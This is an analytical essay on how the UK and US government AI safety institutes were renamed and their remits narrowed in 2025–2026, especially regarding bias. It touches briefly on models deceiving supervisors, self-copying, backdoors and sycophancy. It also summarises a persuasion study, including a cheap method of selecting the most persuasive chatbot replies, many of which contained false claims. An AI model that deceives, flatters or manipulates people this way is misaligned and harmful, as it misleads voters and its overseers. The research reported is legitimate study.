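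Kyle's own department, DSIT, had published a survey two months earlier. For *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the polling firm Savanta interviewed 4,947 adults online in the summer of 2024. Asked how AI would affect various parts of life, 44% expected it to make online news and information less trustworthy, and 40% expected it to harm job opportunities for themselves and their families. Asked where governments most needed to manage AI carefully, they most often chose healthcare (29%), the military (26%) and banking (25%). The military figure gives Kyle some support. But an unfair system could also do a lot of damage in hospitals and banks, so the answers don't separate concern about security from concern about fairness.

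The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) is more relevant because it asked about general-purpose chatbots, whose underlying models the AI Security Institute tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in October and November 2024, before Kyle's announcement. Respondents could choose any number of worries from a list. Half chose biased content and 47% chose harmful content, while the most common worry, at 66%, was that people would lose the ability to think for themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a broad remit for the government's testers and so had an interest in the result, but it drew its sample from a randomly recruited panel and got a response rate of 62%.

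The same survey also contains good evidence in favour of the criminal misuse team. 58% of respondents said they had encountered financial fraud or scams that AI may have generated, and 58% said the same of deepfakes, though many could not tell whether AI was responsible. Respondents were also less uniformly worried about discrimination than campaigners sometimes suggest. Asked about software that judges whether someone will repay a loan, 44% named a lower likelihood of discrimination as one of its benefits.

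Later polls show a similar mixture. MLex's *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (2025) reports that 59% of people in a poll for the Tony Blair Institute saw AI as a risk to national security, while 39% saw it as a risk to the economy. Ipsos polled 3,727 adults in May and June 2025, according to the Oxford Internet Institute. This is the best polling evidence supporting Kyle's position, but it came after his speech and did not compare concern about security with concern about bias.

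A much larger government survey allows a rough comparison. DSIT (2026) collected 30,698 usable responses between November 2025 and March 2026 and found that 80% agreed that legislation was needed to make AI systems safer. It found 71% support for legislation to reduce bias in AI systems, and the same for legislation to prevent AI from replacing jobs. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's polling in late 2025, 91% said that AI systems must treat people fairly, according to TechRound's *Public Don't Trust Tech Companies, Reports Find*. Few people would say that AI should treat them unfairly, so the government's 71% figure on bias is more informative.

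These surveys covered AI's risks and legislation, not the work of a laboratory that most respondents had probably never heard of. They support half of Kyle's claim, since people in Britain do worry about crime and national security and would presumably want a public body to work on them. But most also want the government to act on bias, and nothing in the polling suggests that they would expect such a body to leave it out. On 24 February, Kyle made a different argument, that another part of government was better placed to deal with bias.

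### Who was to deal with bias instead

The press release named no other body to monitor bias in AI now that the institute would not. Meyer asked the government who would do it, and had no reply when he published.

Ten days later Kyle named two pieces of work in his department. He said the Fairness Innovation Challenge supported "the development of socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". He also said the department's work on AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems do what their makers and users claim, made sure that the economy adopted AI safely and responsibly.

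Both programmes are relevant to bias, and arguably closer to where it does harm than a testing laboratory is. But Kyle described one as supporting remedies and the other as helping organisations adopt AI. He did not say that either would test frontier models for bias before release. Only a body with access to those models could carry out that part of the 2023 plan. Later evidence is needed to establish whether either programme took on any of that work in practice.

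### Was Britain following Washington?

Many outside observers thought the change was aimed mainly at the Trump administration. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January, and the AI Action Summit in Paris took place in the same week as Kyle's speech. JD Vance, the US vice president, told the summit that he had not come "to talk about AI safety" but about "AI opportunity". He added that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", as Thian reports in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Sixty countries, including France, China and India, endorsed the summit's declaration on ethical, inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Three days after the summit ended, Britain removed "safety" from its institute's name and ruled out work on bias and free speech.

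Meyer wrote that the new mission "appears to be part" of a strategy of aligning with Trump. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* made a similar inference, that Britain, like the United States, would seek growth through lightly regulated innovation. Both presented this as an interpretation. The main evidence is the timing and the choice of exclusions. Freedom of speech had not been in the remit, so it is difficult to explain why ministers ruled it out unless they wanted to reassure somebody. American conservatives are an obvious candidate, but they may not have been the only one, because online speech was also contentious in British politics.

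Some of the evidence points the other way. The two governments gave different reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. American officials objected to excessive regulation, while the British government complained of a lack of "practical clarity" and raised concerns about global governance and national security. Kyle told ITN that Britain had agreed with the vast majority of the text and had signed other agreements at the summit, but that the declaration had not addressed his national security concerns. That explanation is at least consistent with what he did in Munich three days later.

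Kyle's speech also included things Vance would not have said. Kyle praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, and said Britain would examine all models, wherever they came from. He called loss of control catastrophic and cited the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the Bletchley summit that Vance had mocked. If he was trying to please Washington, he did so mainly through the institute's new name and the topics it excluded, and did not change the testing of American companies' models.

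Vance's speech probably didn't cause the change by itself. Three days later, Kyle announced a new team, a partnership with the Home Office and an agreement with a large AI company, and officials can't usually arrange all that so quickly. But they would have known since November 2024 that Trump was returning to office, so the government had three months to prepare for him if it wanted to.

The agreement was with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it on 13 February, and the department announced it in the same press release as the institute's new name. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) contains little to suggest that the agreement and the new name were part of a bargain, although the joint announcement made that easy to suspect. The memorandum is voluntary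 and not legally binding, and it contains nothing about the institute's remit. The two sides agreed to explore how AI could help people find government information and services online, to consider work on science and supply chains, and to use Anthropic's data on how people use its models. They also agreed to continue the company's existing research with the institute on "the capabilities and security risks of AI systems". The agreement later led to a pilot of an AI assistant for the government's website, which Anthropic said would begin by helping people look for work.

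The agreement is better evidence that ministers wanted economic growth, a motive they stated openly. In January the government had published an AI action plan, and the prime minister had told ministers to make AI adoption a top priority. Kyle argued in Munich that businesses would only use AI if they could trust it, and the department wrote that a "revitalised" institute would raise public confidence and so speed up adoption. Kyle also said the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access". The growth motive explains why a government in a hurry to promote AI would keep its testers and advertise their work on serious dangers, but not why the testers had to stop working on bias, since people often distrust AI because they think it will treat them unfairly.

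A more practical version of the Washington explanation could fill that gap. The institute relied on companies, most of them American, to give it access to their models voluntarily. If the new administration had come to see the institute as a censor or an enforcer of diversity policies, those companies would have had a reason to cooperate less. Dropping bias as a subject and disclaiming any interest in free speech removed the topics most likely to cause a dispute with the administration, while leaving the research on weapons, hacking and loss of control largely intact. Kyle's remark that his scientists were not politicians fits this reading well, but neither he nor his department gave relations with Washington as a reason.

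## What changed in the United States in 2025, and why?

In January and March 2025, the Trump administration targeted the subject of bias in AI, which officials began to treat as political ideology. In June, the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the center's name and gave it a new list of duties. Britain had renamed its institute almost four months earlier, so Kyle can't have copied the American name, though he may have anticipated the American policy.

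Trump's officials were more open than Kyle about their motives. They wanted American companies to beat foreign competitors, and they believed that left-wing ideas had entered AI models and the government's guidance on them.

### The first months

Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, according to TechYes. On 23 January he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The center lost the order that many of its tasks were based on, but after both decisions it was still part of NIST and still had its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

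The administration then sent mixed signals. Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, told senators at his confirmation hearing that NIST had "some of the greatest scientists in the world" and praised its work on AI. A few weeks later, the administration was preparing to dismiss many of the center's recently hired staff, which Fortune (2025) noted was inconsistent with Lutnick's remarks. The White House had also left the center's staff out of the American delegation to the Paris summit. Axios (2025) described innovation, national security and competition as the main influences on the White House's AI policy. The center could serve national security by testing whether models could help with weapons, but its name was a liability.

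### The new terms for partner researchers

NIST made its first known change to the center's written aims in the agreement that members of its research consortium sign. Wired first reported the change in March, in an article that EMEA Tribune republished as *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST had deleted "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and now asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

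NIST sent out the new agreement in early March, according to *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*. The old one had encouraged members to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models, including gender and racial discrimination. NIST also removed passages about tools for authenticating content, tracking where it came from and labelling synthetic material. It asked one working group to develop testing tools "to expand America's global AI position".

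According to Wired, NIST deleted the three phrases from its own list of wanted skills, so members could still study fairness, but NIST was no longer asking for it. Two of the phrases had been in the consortium's 2023 founding notice. Some people have described the change more strongly, as an order to researchers to stop using the phrases. Biometric Update's *As Trump’s AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, for example, reports that NIST told scientists to remove them from their objectives.

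Wired could not establish whether anyone in the White House had written the new terms, or whether they would change much of the research. Stella Biderman, who runs EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that worked with the center, said the changes were "pretty much coming straight from the White House". She wasn't surprised that the center had to rewrite its plan "to continue to exist". Her explanation is plausible, because the phrase "ideological bias" comes from Trump's January order. But NIST's managers could have borrowed it without being asked, to make the center look less like a Biden project, and it is hard to tell from outside which happened.

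### Lutnick's statement of 3 June

In May the administration was still planning to keep the word "safety" in the institute's name. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* cites two sources for the planned name, one of whom had seen an early draft of the press release. The draft gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before, including work with other countries. Officials have not explained why they changed the name again before the announcement, but the draft suggests that they decided to keep the center's testing before they decided to drop "safety".

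Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on 3 June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", then said in the next sentence that the center would keep AI systems "secure to our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) called the language "somewhat contradictory".

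The complaint is also hard to connect to the center, which had no power to regulate or censor anyone. Lutnick was presumably thinking of Biden's AI policy as a whole. The duties listed after his remarks were much closer to what the center had been doing. The table compares them with the tasks the center had taken on by the end of 2024, most of them from Biden's National Security Memorandum.

| Subject | By the end of 2024 | Statement of 3 June 2025 |
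|---|---|---|
| Contact with AI companies | Government's main point of contact | Kept |
| Agreements with developers | Voluntary | Kept, and extended to private evaluators |
| Hacking, biological and chemical weapons | Tests required | Kept, as examples of "demonstrable risks" |
| AI that acts maliciously on its own, or builds more AI that can do harm | Tests required | Not mentioned |
| Discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression | Tests "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
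| Authenticating AI-generated content | Standards planned | Not mentioned |
| Work with defence and security agencies | Through the TRAINS taskforce | Kept, with the intelligence agencies named |
| Adversaries' AI systems | No separate task | Added |
| Foreign regulation of American AI | No task | Added, to "guard against" it |

The center kept its most distinctive work. It would still lead unclassified tests of what AI systems could do, by agreement with their developers, and share methods with the departments of defence, energy and homeland security. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped lead the 2024 campaign to write the center into law, welcomed this. The group called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published through MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

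The 2024 memorandum and Lutnick's statement both described the center's tests as unclassified, but new agreements with companies, which NIST (2026) announced in May 2026, also support testing in classified settings. Developers often remove some or all of the safeguards from the models they give the center, so that testers can see what the models can do without them. The TRAINS taskforce still brings in evaluators from other agencies.

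Lutnick narrowed the remit mainly by leaving things out. He listed six duties for the center, none of which mentioned bias, whereas Kyle had said outright that the UK institute would stop working on it. Lutnick left out the whole clause on rights in Biden's memorandum, which is odd given his complaint about censorship. The clause had covered freedom of expression as well as discrimination, so he could have cited it as a reason to test whether AI models suppress lawful speech.

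He added two duties concerning foreign AI systems. The center would compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign ones, and report on the state of international competition. It would also look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when it receives a particular input. TechYes thought the likely target was DeepSeek, the Chinese company that Kyle had mentioned in Munich. Kyle had told the UK institute to test models from every country, but he hadn't asked it to compare countries.

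The duty concerning foreign regulation was a bigger departure. Lutnick asked the center to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The center was to conduct diplomacy on behalf of an industry while testing that industry's products. A critic in Tech Policy Press wrote that the center now seemed interested in "capture" rather than collaboration, but granted that Biden's version had also served American dominance. The critic was too pessimistic about collaboration with Britain, at least, since NIST lists joint work between the center and the UK institute in 2026.

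### Loss of control

Lutnick's statement does not mention loss of control. Biden's memorandum hadn't used that phrase for the center's tests either, but it required tests of "system autonomy," which covered much of the same risk. The June duties include no equivalent tests.

Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and "such as" leaves some room for work on loss of control. But "demonstrable" could be used to exclude anything on the catastrophic-risk camp's list that hasn't happened yet. A tester can demonstrate that a model is able to copy itself to another computer or deceive the person supervising it. Nobody can demonstrate in a laboratory that people will lose control of AI, and testing would be of limited use once it had happened outside one. The center's director could therefore count those abilities as demonstrable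 risks or dismiss the whole subject as speculation, depending on their sympathies.

The statement does list looking for "covert, malicious behavior" among the center's tasks, which is close to what people in this camp worry about, but only in adversaries' systems. A Chinese model that deceived its users would clearly fall under that task, while the center would have to rely on another part of its mandate to examine a Californian model that did the same.

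Kyle, by contrast, had explicitly kept loss of control in the UK institute's remit, so narrowing the remit mostly hurt the present-day-harms camp. The American text dropped both the tests of autonomy and the clause on discrimination, so both camps lost something. The catastrophic-risk camp still did better, because it also cares about biological weapons and hacking, which Lutnick put first.

### The AI Action Plan and the order on “woke AI”

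The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It contains nearly a hundred actions for federal agencies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), and several gave the center more work. One was to work with leading American AI developers. Another concerned incident response, meaning what governments and companies do when an AI system fails or causes damage. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of NIST slides, quotes the plan's call for NIST, "including CAISI", to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries on standards and response frameworks. The aim was to limit harm to critical services "if systems fail", which can happen without a criminal or a foreign enemy. The plan also gave the center a supporting part in a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on how to interpret and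 control AI systems. The incident response and research tasks brought the center closer to the dangers of AI itself than Lutnick's statement had.

In the plan's best-known instruction to NIST, the White House told the agency to take three subjects out of its AI Risk Management Framework: climate change, misinformation, and "Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion" (quoted by Brookings). The instruction threatened NIST's main guidance on bias but did not change the center's own duties.

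It is unclear how much the instruction required NIST to remove. It mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion, but not bias or discrimination. NIST could argue that the framework's passages on harmful bias should stay, because a lender whose software wrongly turns down black applicants has an accuracy problem and a legal one, whatever it thinks of diversity programmes. Someone who regards all concern about racial bias as part of "DEI" would want those passages removed.

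Trump signed the order on "woke AI" on 23 July at an AI summit in Washington. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, as Michigan Public (2025) reported. The order allows federal agencies to buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, only if the developers have followed two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as "an existential threat to reliable AI", using a word that the catastrophic-risk camp applies to human extinction.

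A purchasing rule can influence products that the government never buys, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for federal customers. The rule does not by itself require the center to test anything. But the center later signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support the evaluation of AI during federal procurement. Officials could use that arrangement to request a technical test of ideological neutrality.

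### Two meanings of “bias”

The UK institute's founding paper and Biden's memorandum used "bias" mainly to mean the unequal treatment of groups of people, while Trump's orders used it to mean political slant. A developer can therefore reduce one kind of bias and still be accused of the other.

Suppose a model rates job applicants, and testers find that it gives lower scores to applicants with names common among black Americans. The model is biased in the older sense of the word, and its developer should correct it, perhaps by training it on examples in which the names make no difference. Officials following the July order might not object to that. But suppose the developer also trains the model to tell employers about unconscious bias, the idea that people discriminate without meaning to. As another article in Tech Policy Press points out, the order lists "unconscious bias" among the ideological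 concepts that, in its account, diversity programmes wrongly put into models, so this remedy for bias would itself count as bias under the order.

NIST had already removed "AI fairness" from the consortium agreement in March and inserted "ideological bias". Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, objected to merging a research subject with a political complaint. The Tech Policy Press article on the July order argues that the administration was redefining neutrality "through a political lens".

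AI systems do have political slants, and it is reasonable for a public body to measure them. Huge numbers of people ask chatbots about abortion, immigration and elections. Elon Musk, then an adviser to Trump, often cited a Google model that had debated whether misgendering someone would be wrong even if it prevented a nuclear apocalypse. Wired noted that research has found political bias against both liberals and conservatives, and cited a 2021 study that found Twitter's recommendation system tended to favour right-leaning views. A laboratory could test for political slant by asking a model matched questions about both parties, and there is no technical reason it couldn't test for discrimination as well.

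However, the examples of ideology in the administration's definition all came from the left, so a model that repeated conservative claims too readily would be much less likely to attract attention. Whitford (2025) observed in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that NIST had long guarded its reputation for staying out of politics, which is difficult to maintain while carrying out an instruction like this.

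Kyle had dealt with the politics of bias by taking the subject away from his scientists. Trump's order instead kept the subject but had politicians define bias. Neither government left its testers free to measure unequal treatment and publish their findings as a normal part of their job.

### The renamings that followed

The international group that linked the institutes also dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025. Nine countries and the European Union had launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its mission statement, the network said it hoped to begin "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). After a meeting in San Diego in early December, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.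 The UK institute announced this on 8 December, according to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's "evolving priorities" and a wish for the science of evaluation to keep pace with the technology. The network's members did not say that the United States had asked for the change. It had little need to ask, because neither founding institute still had "safety" in its name, and American officials can more easily take part in a network about measurement than one about safety.

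The network's new title describes its work. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists points of agreement from San Diego, such as that testers should report their methods openly and check models in several languages. Members left open whether a test should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. Leaving this open would have been strange for a network of safety institutes, but it is natural for one about measurement, since many useful measurements have nothing to do with danger.

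On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the change to the Action Plan, which had recommended using the consortium to build a science of measurement that would "promote the development of AI". In the formal notice, NIST (2026) wrote that it might ask existing members to sign amendments reflecting the group's new direction.

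The consortium still uses the word "bias", but with yet another meaning. One of its six task groups is called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, or BENGAL, and works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. According to NIST, the group will study misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. Misinformation was one of the three subjects that the White House had told NIST to remove from its framework, but studying it was apparently still acceptable when the research served intelligence analysts.

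The center's third name came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". He complained about it at the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025 and suggested "supreme intelligence" that December, according to *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026). He settled on "Super Intelligence" in a speech to the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

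The order applies "Super Intelligence" to whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, so it includes a bank's lending software. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, so a reader could easily mistake the American office for one set up to deal with such AI. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a better definition for Congress to consider.

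The center's duties barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same six duties that Lutnick gave in June 2025, in the same order, but replaces "AI" with "SI". The only other difference is that the center now works on standards with "NIST staff", whereas Lutnick had named a particular NIST laboratory. NIST had made that edit by April 2026.

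Agencies have mostly complied with the order, although Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on several departments' websites. The two terms also appear side by side in NIST's list of the center's news. The center is asking for comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft called *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone with a task such as making a weapon. Both governments wanted their institutes to measure it when they still called the subject AI safety.

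## Did work on bias and societal harm actually stop?

The UK institute seems to have published no tests for bias since February 2024, a year before Kyle took the subject out of its remit. Most of its other work on societal impacts continued after the renaming, and some grew considerably. The US center had only three months to start testing for bias before Trump took office. It has since checked Chinese models for Communist Party propaganda, which is similar to testing for misinformation.

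The table takes the six societal impacts from Britain's 2023 founding paper and compares the institute's published work on each.

| Subject in 2023 | Before February 2025 | After February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological effects | Survey on human-like chatbots | Studies of emotional reliance and of chatbots that flatter users | Continued and grew |
| Privacy harms | No published tests | Joint tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information | Never begun as a separate subject |
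| Manipulation and persuasion | Persuasion experiments began in December 2024 | Experiments finished and published | Continued and grew |
| Biased outputs | Tests of image stereotypes and careers advice | No published tests | Ended by early 2024, with no clear successor |
| Damage to democracy and trust | One disinformation test | Study of voters who use chatbots | Continued and grew |
| Systemic discrimination | No published tests | No published tests | Never begun |

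The AI Security Institute published more than 70 blog posts between the renaming and late October 2026, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias or discrimination. But the summary of the February 2024 post that contained the bias tests doesn't mention them either, so a small test would be easy to miss. The institute also keeps some of its results confidential, so its published work doesn't show everything its staff do.

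Some of the entries are debatable. In July 2025 the international network of institutes tested whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, leak sensitive information. The network tested for leaks alongside fraud and cyber-attacks and seems to have treated all three as security problems, but the leak tests could also be called privacy work, because a leak harms the person whose information is exposed.

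The institute's careers-advice test compared the advice a chatbot gave to invented teenagers from richer and poorer backgrounds. This is closer to measuring biased outputs than to studying systemic discrimination, which usually means a pattern in how an institution, such as an employer or a benefits office, treats people. The test could still count as work on systemic discrimination if the term is read more broadly.

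The early work on democracy is also hard to classify. Before the Bletchley summit, the institute asked a model to invent a social media user who could spread disinformation, and the model produced a convincing one. The institute reported this as misuse, alongside hacking, rather than as a societal impact.

### The bias tests

The AI Safety Institute (2024) described two bias projects in its February paper on evaluations. In the first, staff repeated a 2023 study by Bianchi and colleagues, who had found that image generators produce stereotyped pictures of people. They gave the same prompts to a newer and wider range of models and took the first 12 images from each. The newer models made better pictures, but the stereotypes remained. In some cases the prompt "a poor white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

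The second project was a new test in which a language model acted as a teenager's friend, as some apps do, and recommended a career. Staff wrote profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, then changed only the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs. They tested career advice because a biased answer could affect how much someone earns.

One of the teenagers liked French and history. When told that the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%. A gap this large is hard to justify, even though a poorer teenager may have good reasons to avoid some careers. The institute gave figures for only this example and did not name the model, so the test doesn't show how common such gaps were.

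This test took few resources, needed no secret knowledge, and produced a clear result. It also required the staff to decide which differences in treatment were unfair, which Kyle later said they should not do.

The institute was already moving away from bias when it published these results. In the same paper, it said it would build on the bias work by studying how people really use chatbots, focusing particularly on "psychological and epistemic impacts" (epistemic impacts are effects on what people believe and how they come to believe it). In November 2024, *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models and that its tests covered "the impacts on society". It gave persuasion and manipulation as examples of risks to measure, but did not mention bias.

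The choice of staff may explain part of this. In October 2023, the institute announced Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias, as a research director. Four months later, Hogarth (2024) said in *Third progress report* that she and the institute had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could focus on other projects. The societal work went to Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, and a team with that leadership would naturally take more interest in persuasion than in discrimination.

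The AI Security Institute also had a scientific reason to study persuasion rather than bias. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, it said it looked for societal impacts that were "closely coupled with capability progress". A more capable model may well be more persuasive. Bias has no simple relationship with capability, and the institute had found that newer image models made better pictures with the same stereotypes. An institute set up to warn ministers about the next generation of models might reasonably leave a persistent problem like bias to others. But it has not applied this rule strictly, since it also studies emotional attachment to companion apps, which don't need the most advanced models.

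Judging by what the institute had published, Kyle was therefore roughly right that it was not working on bias by 2025. But the institute had reduced that work while bias was still in its remit, and a later director could have restarted it, which Kyle's announcement made much harder.

### Whether another part of government took over

Kyle had named two other programmes in his department that dealt with bias, the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the work on AI assurance, but the institute's plans show no sign of a handover to either. *Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published in May 2025, named only security bodies as government partners at the start, including the National Cyber Security Centre and the defence science laboratory. It is unclear how long the Fairness Innovation Challenge lasted after Kyle's statement, how much money it had, or whether any of its projects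 involved a frontier model. Until that is known, the safest conclusion is that the institute stopped testing models for bias and that no other public body has clearly taken over.

### The persuasion experiments

The best evidence that other societal work survived is a large study of political persuasion. It ran from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025, and Kyle renamed the institute during that time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied how far chatbots could change people's political opinions and what made some more persuasive than others. Five of the ten authors, including Summerfield, worked at the institute. The study later appeared in *Science*.

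The researchers recruited and paid British adults online. The published total is 76,977 participants, some of whom had more than one conversation. Each participant rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, talked with one of 19 language models, and then rated the statements again. The researchers told the model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

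On average across the conditions, the models moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with the control group. Someone who started at 40 would typically end at about 49. Talking with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, was 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, remained.

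The researchers then compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Training a second model to choose the most persuasive replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
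| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personal information had the smallest effect, which is surprising because people often worry that AI will tailor propaganda to each voter. Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same post-training. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness, although the institute's *Trends Report* says there is one.

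The third method in the table is the most worrying for security, because it doesn't require a frontier model. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the trained model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. A political group with little money could probably do something similar.

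The persuasive models worked mostly by making a lot of factual claims, many of them wrong. A language model with web search rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and the researchers checked a sample of its ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. But when they told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its accuracy fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive features would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

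When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive, so false claims aren't necessarily more persuasive than true ones. The AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggested that a model that has to produce many facts may run out of good ones. It also said there was little evidence so far of anyone using chatbots for malicious persuasion on a large scale. Participants were paid, and few people may otherwise choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about taxation.

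The experiments fit the societal heading of 2023 very well and also fit the new remit. A foreign government could use such a chatbot to influence an election, so ministers could call the work security research without asking the researchers to change anything. The work could still have caused Kyle trouble, because he had just promised that his scientists were not looking into freedom of speech, and they were helping to rate hundreds of thousands of political claims for accuracy. The claims came from chatbots, so nobody's speech was at risk, but a hostile politician might not have made that distinction.

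### Voters and emotional reliance

The institute has also studied ordinary political use of chatbots, where nobody has told the model to persuade. Its *Trends Report* describes a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, in which 32% of chatbot users said they had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. The institute estimated that this was equivalent to 13% of eligible voters.

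It then compared people who researched political issues with a chatbot and people who searched the internet. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, by almost exactly the same amount. The institute noted that other studies had found more harm. Its own two studies are compatible, because answering a voter's question is a different task from following instructions to win an argument. Together they suggest that the main danger comes from the people who instruct chatbots, which again suits a remit built around misuse.

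The institute also studies emotional reliance on AI, which is harder to describe as misuse. In a survey of 2,028 people in Britain, designed to match the census, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. About 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These figures measure how common such use is, not whether it causes harm.

The institute looked for signs of harm in an online forum for users of Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. When the service went down, hourly posts rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many were negative. Large numbers of people described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some reported sleeping badly or neglecting their responsibilities. These posters are probably among the keenest users, so their experience may not be typical, but it suggests that some people depend heavily on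 these products.

The institute's more recent work covers related subjects. In April 2026 it published research finding that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, depends partly on how users phrase their messages. In June it released a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked, in speech as well as text and in five languages. The institute has given five blog posts the label "Human Influence", one from the year before the renaming and four from the 20 months after it.

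Careers advice also reappeared, in a different form, in the institute's 2025 research agenda. The institute said it would study whether people who ask AI for advice on health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. Such a study could easily compare the advice given to richer and poorer people, but the agenda doesn't mention such a comparison.

### Societal resilience

The institute described societal resilience as a new activity for 2025. A team would monitor how people and organisations use AI, and look for risks that only appear when its use is widespread. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* lists four priorities:

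- critical overreliance, such as operators of an energy grid trusting AI that turns out to be wrong
- emotional dependence, especially among young and vulnerable people
- fraud and other crime
- instability in financial markets as AI agents react to one another

Much of this resembles what the Ada Lovelace Institute asked for in 2024, when it argued that testers should study AI where people use it. The AI Security Institute has partly done so. It examined more than 1,000 tools that let AI agents do financial work, and found that newer ones increasingly allowed agents to act by themselves, for example by transferring money. It also gave 20 outside research projects grants of up to £200,000 each to work on protecting critical infrastructure and other systems that society depends on, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Some of these projects may have touched on fairness, since the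 institute mentioned healthcare as one of the areas where AI brings risks.

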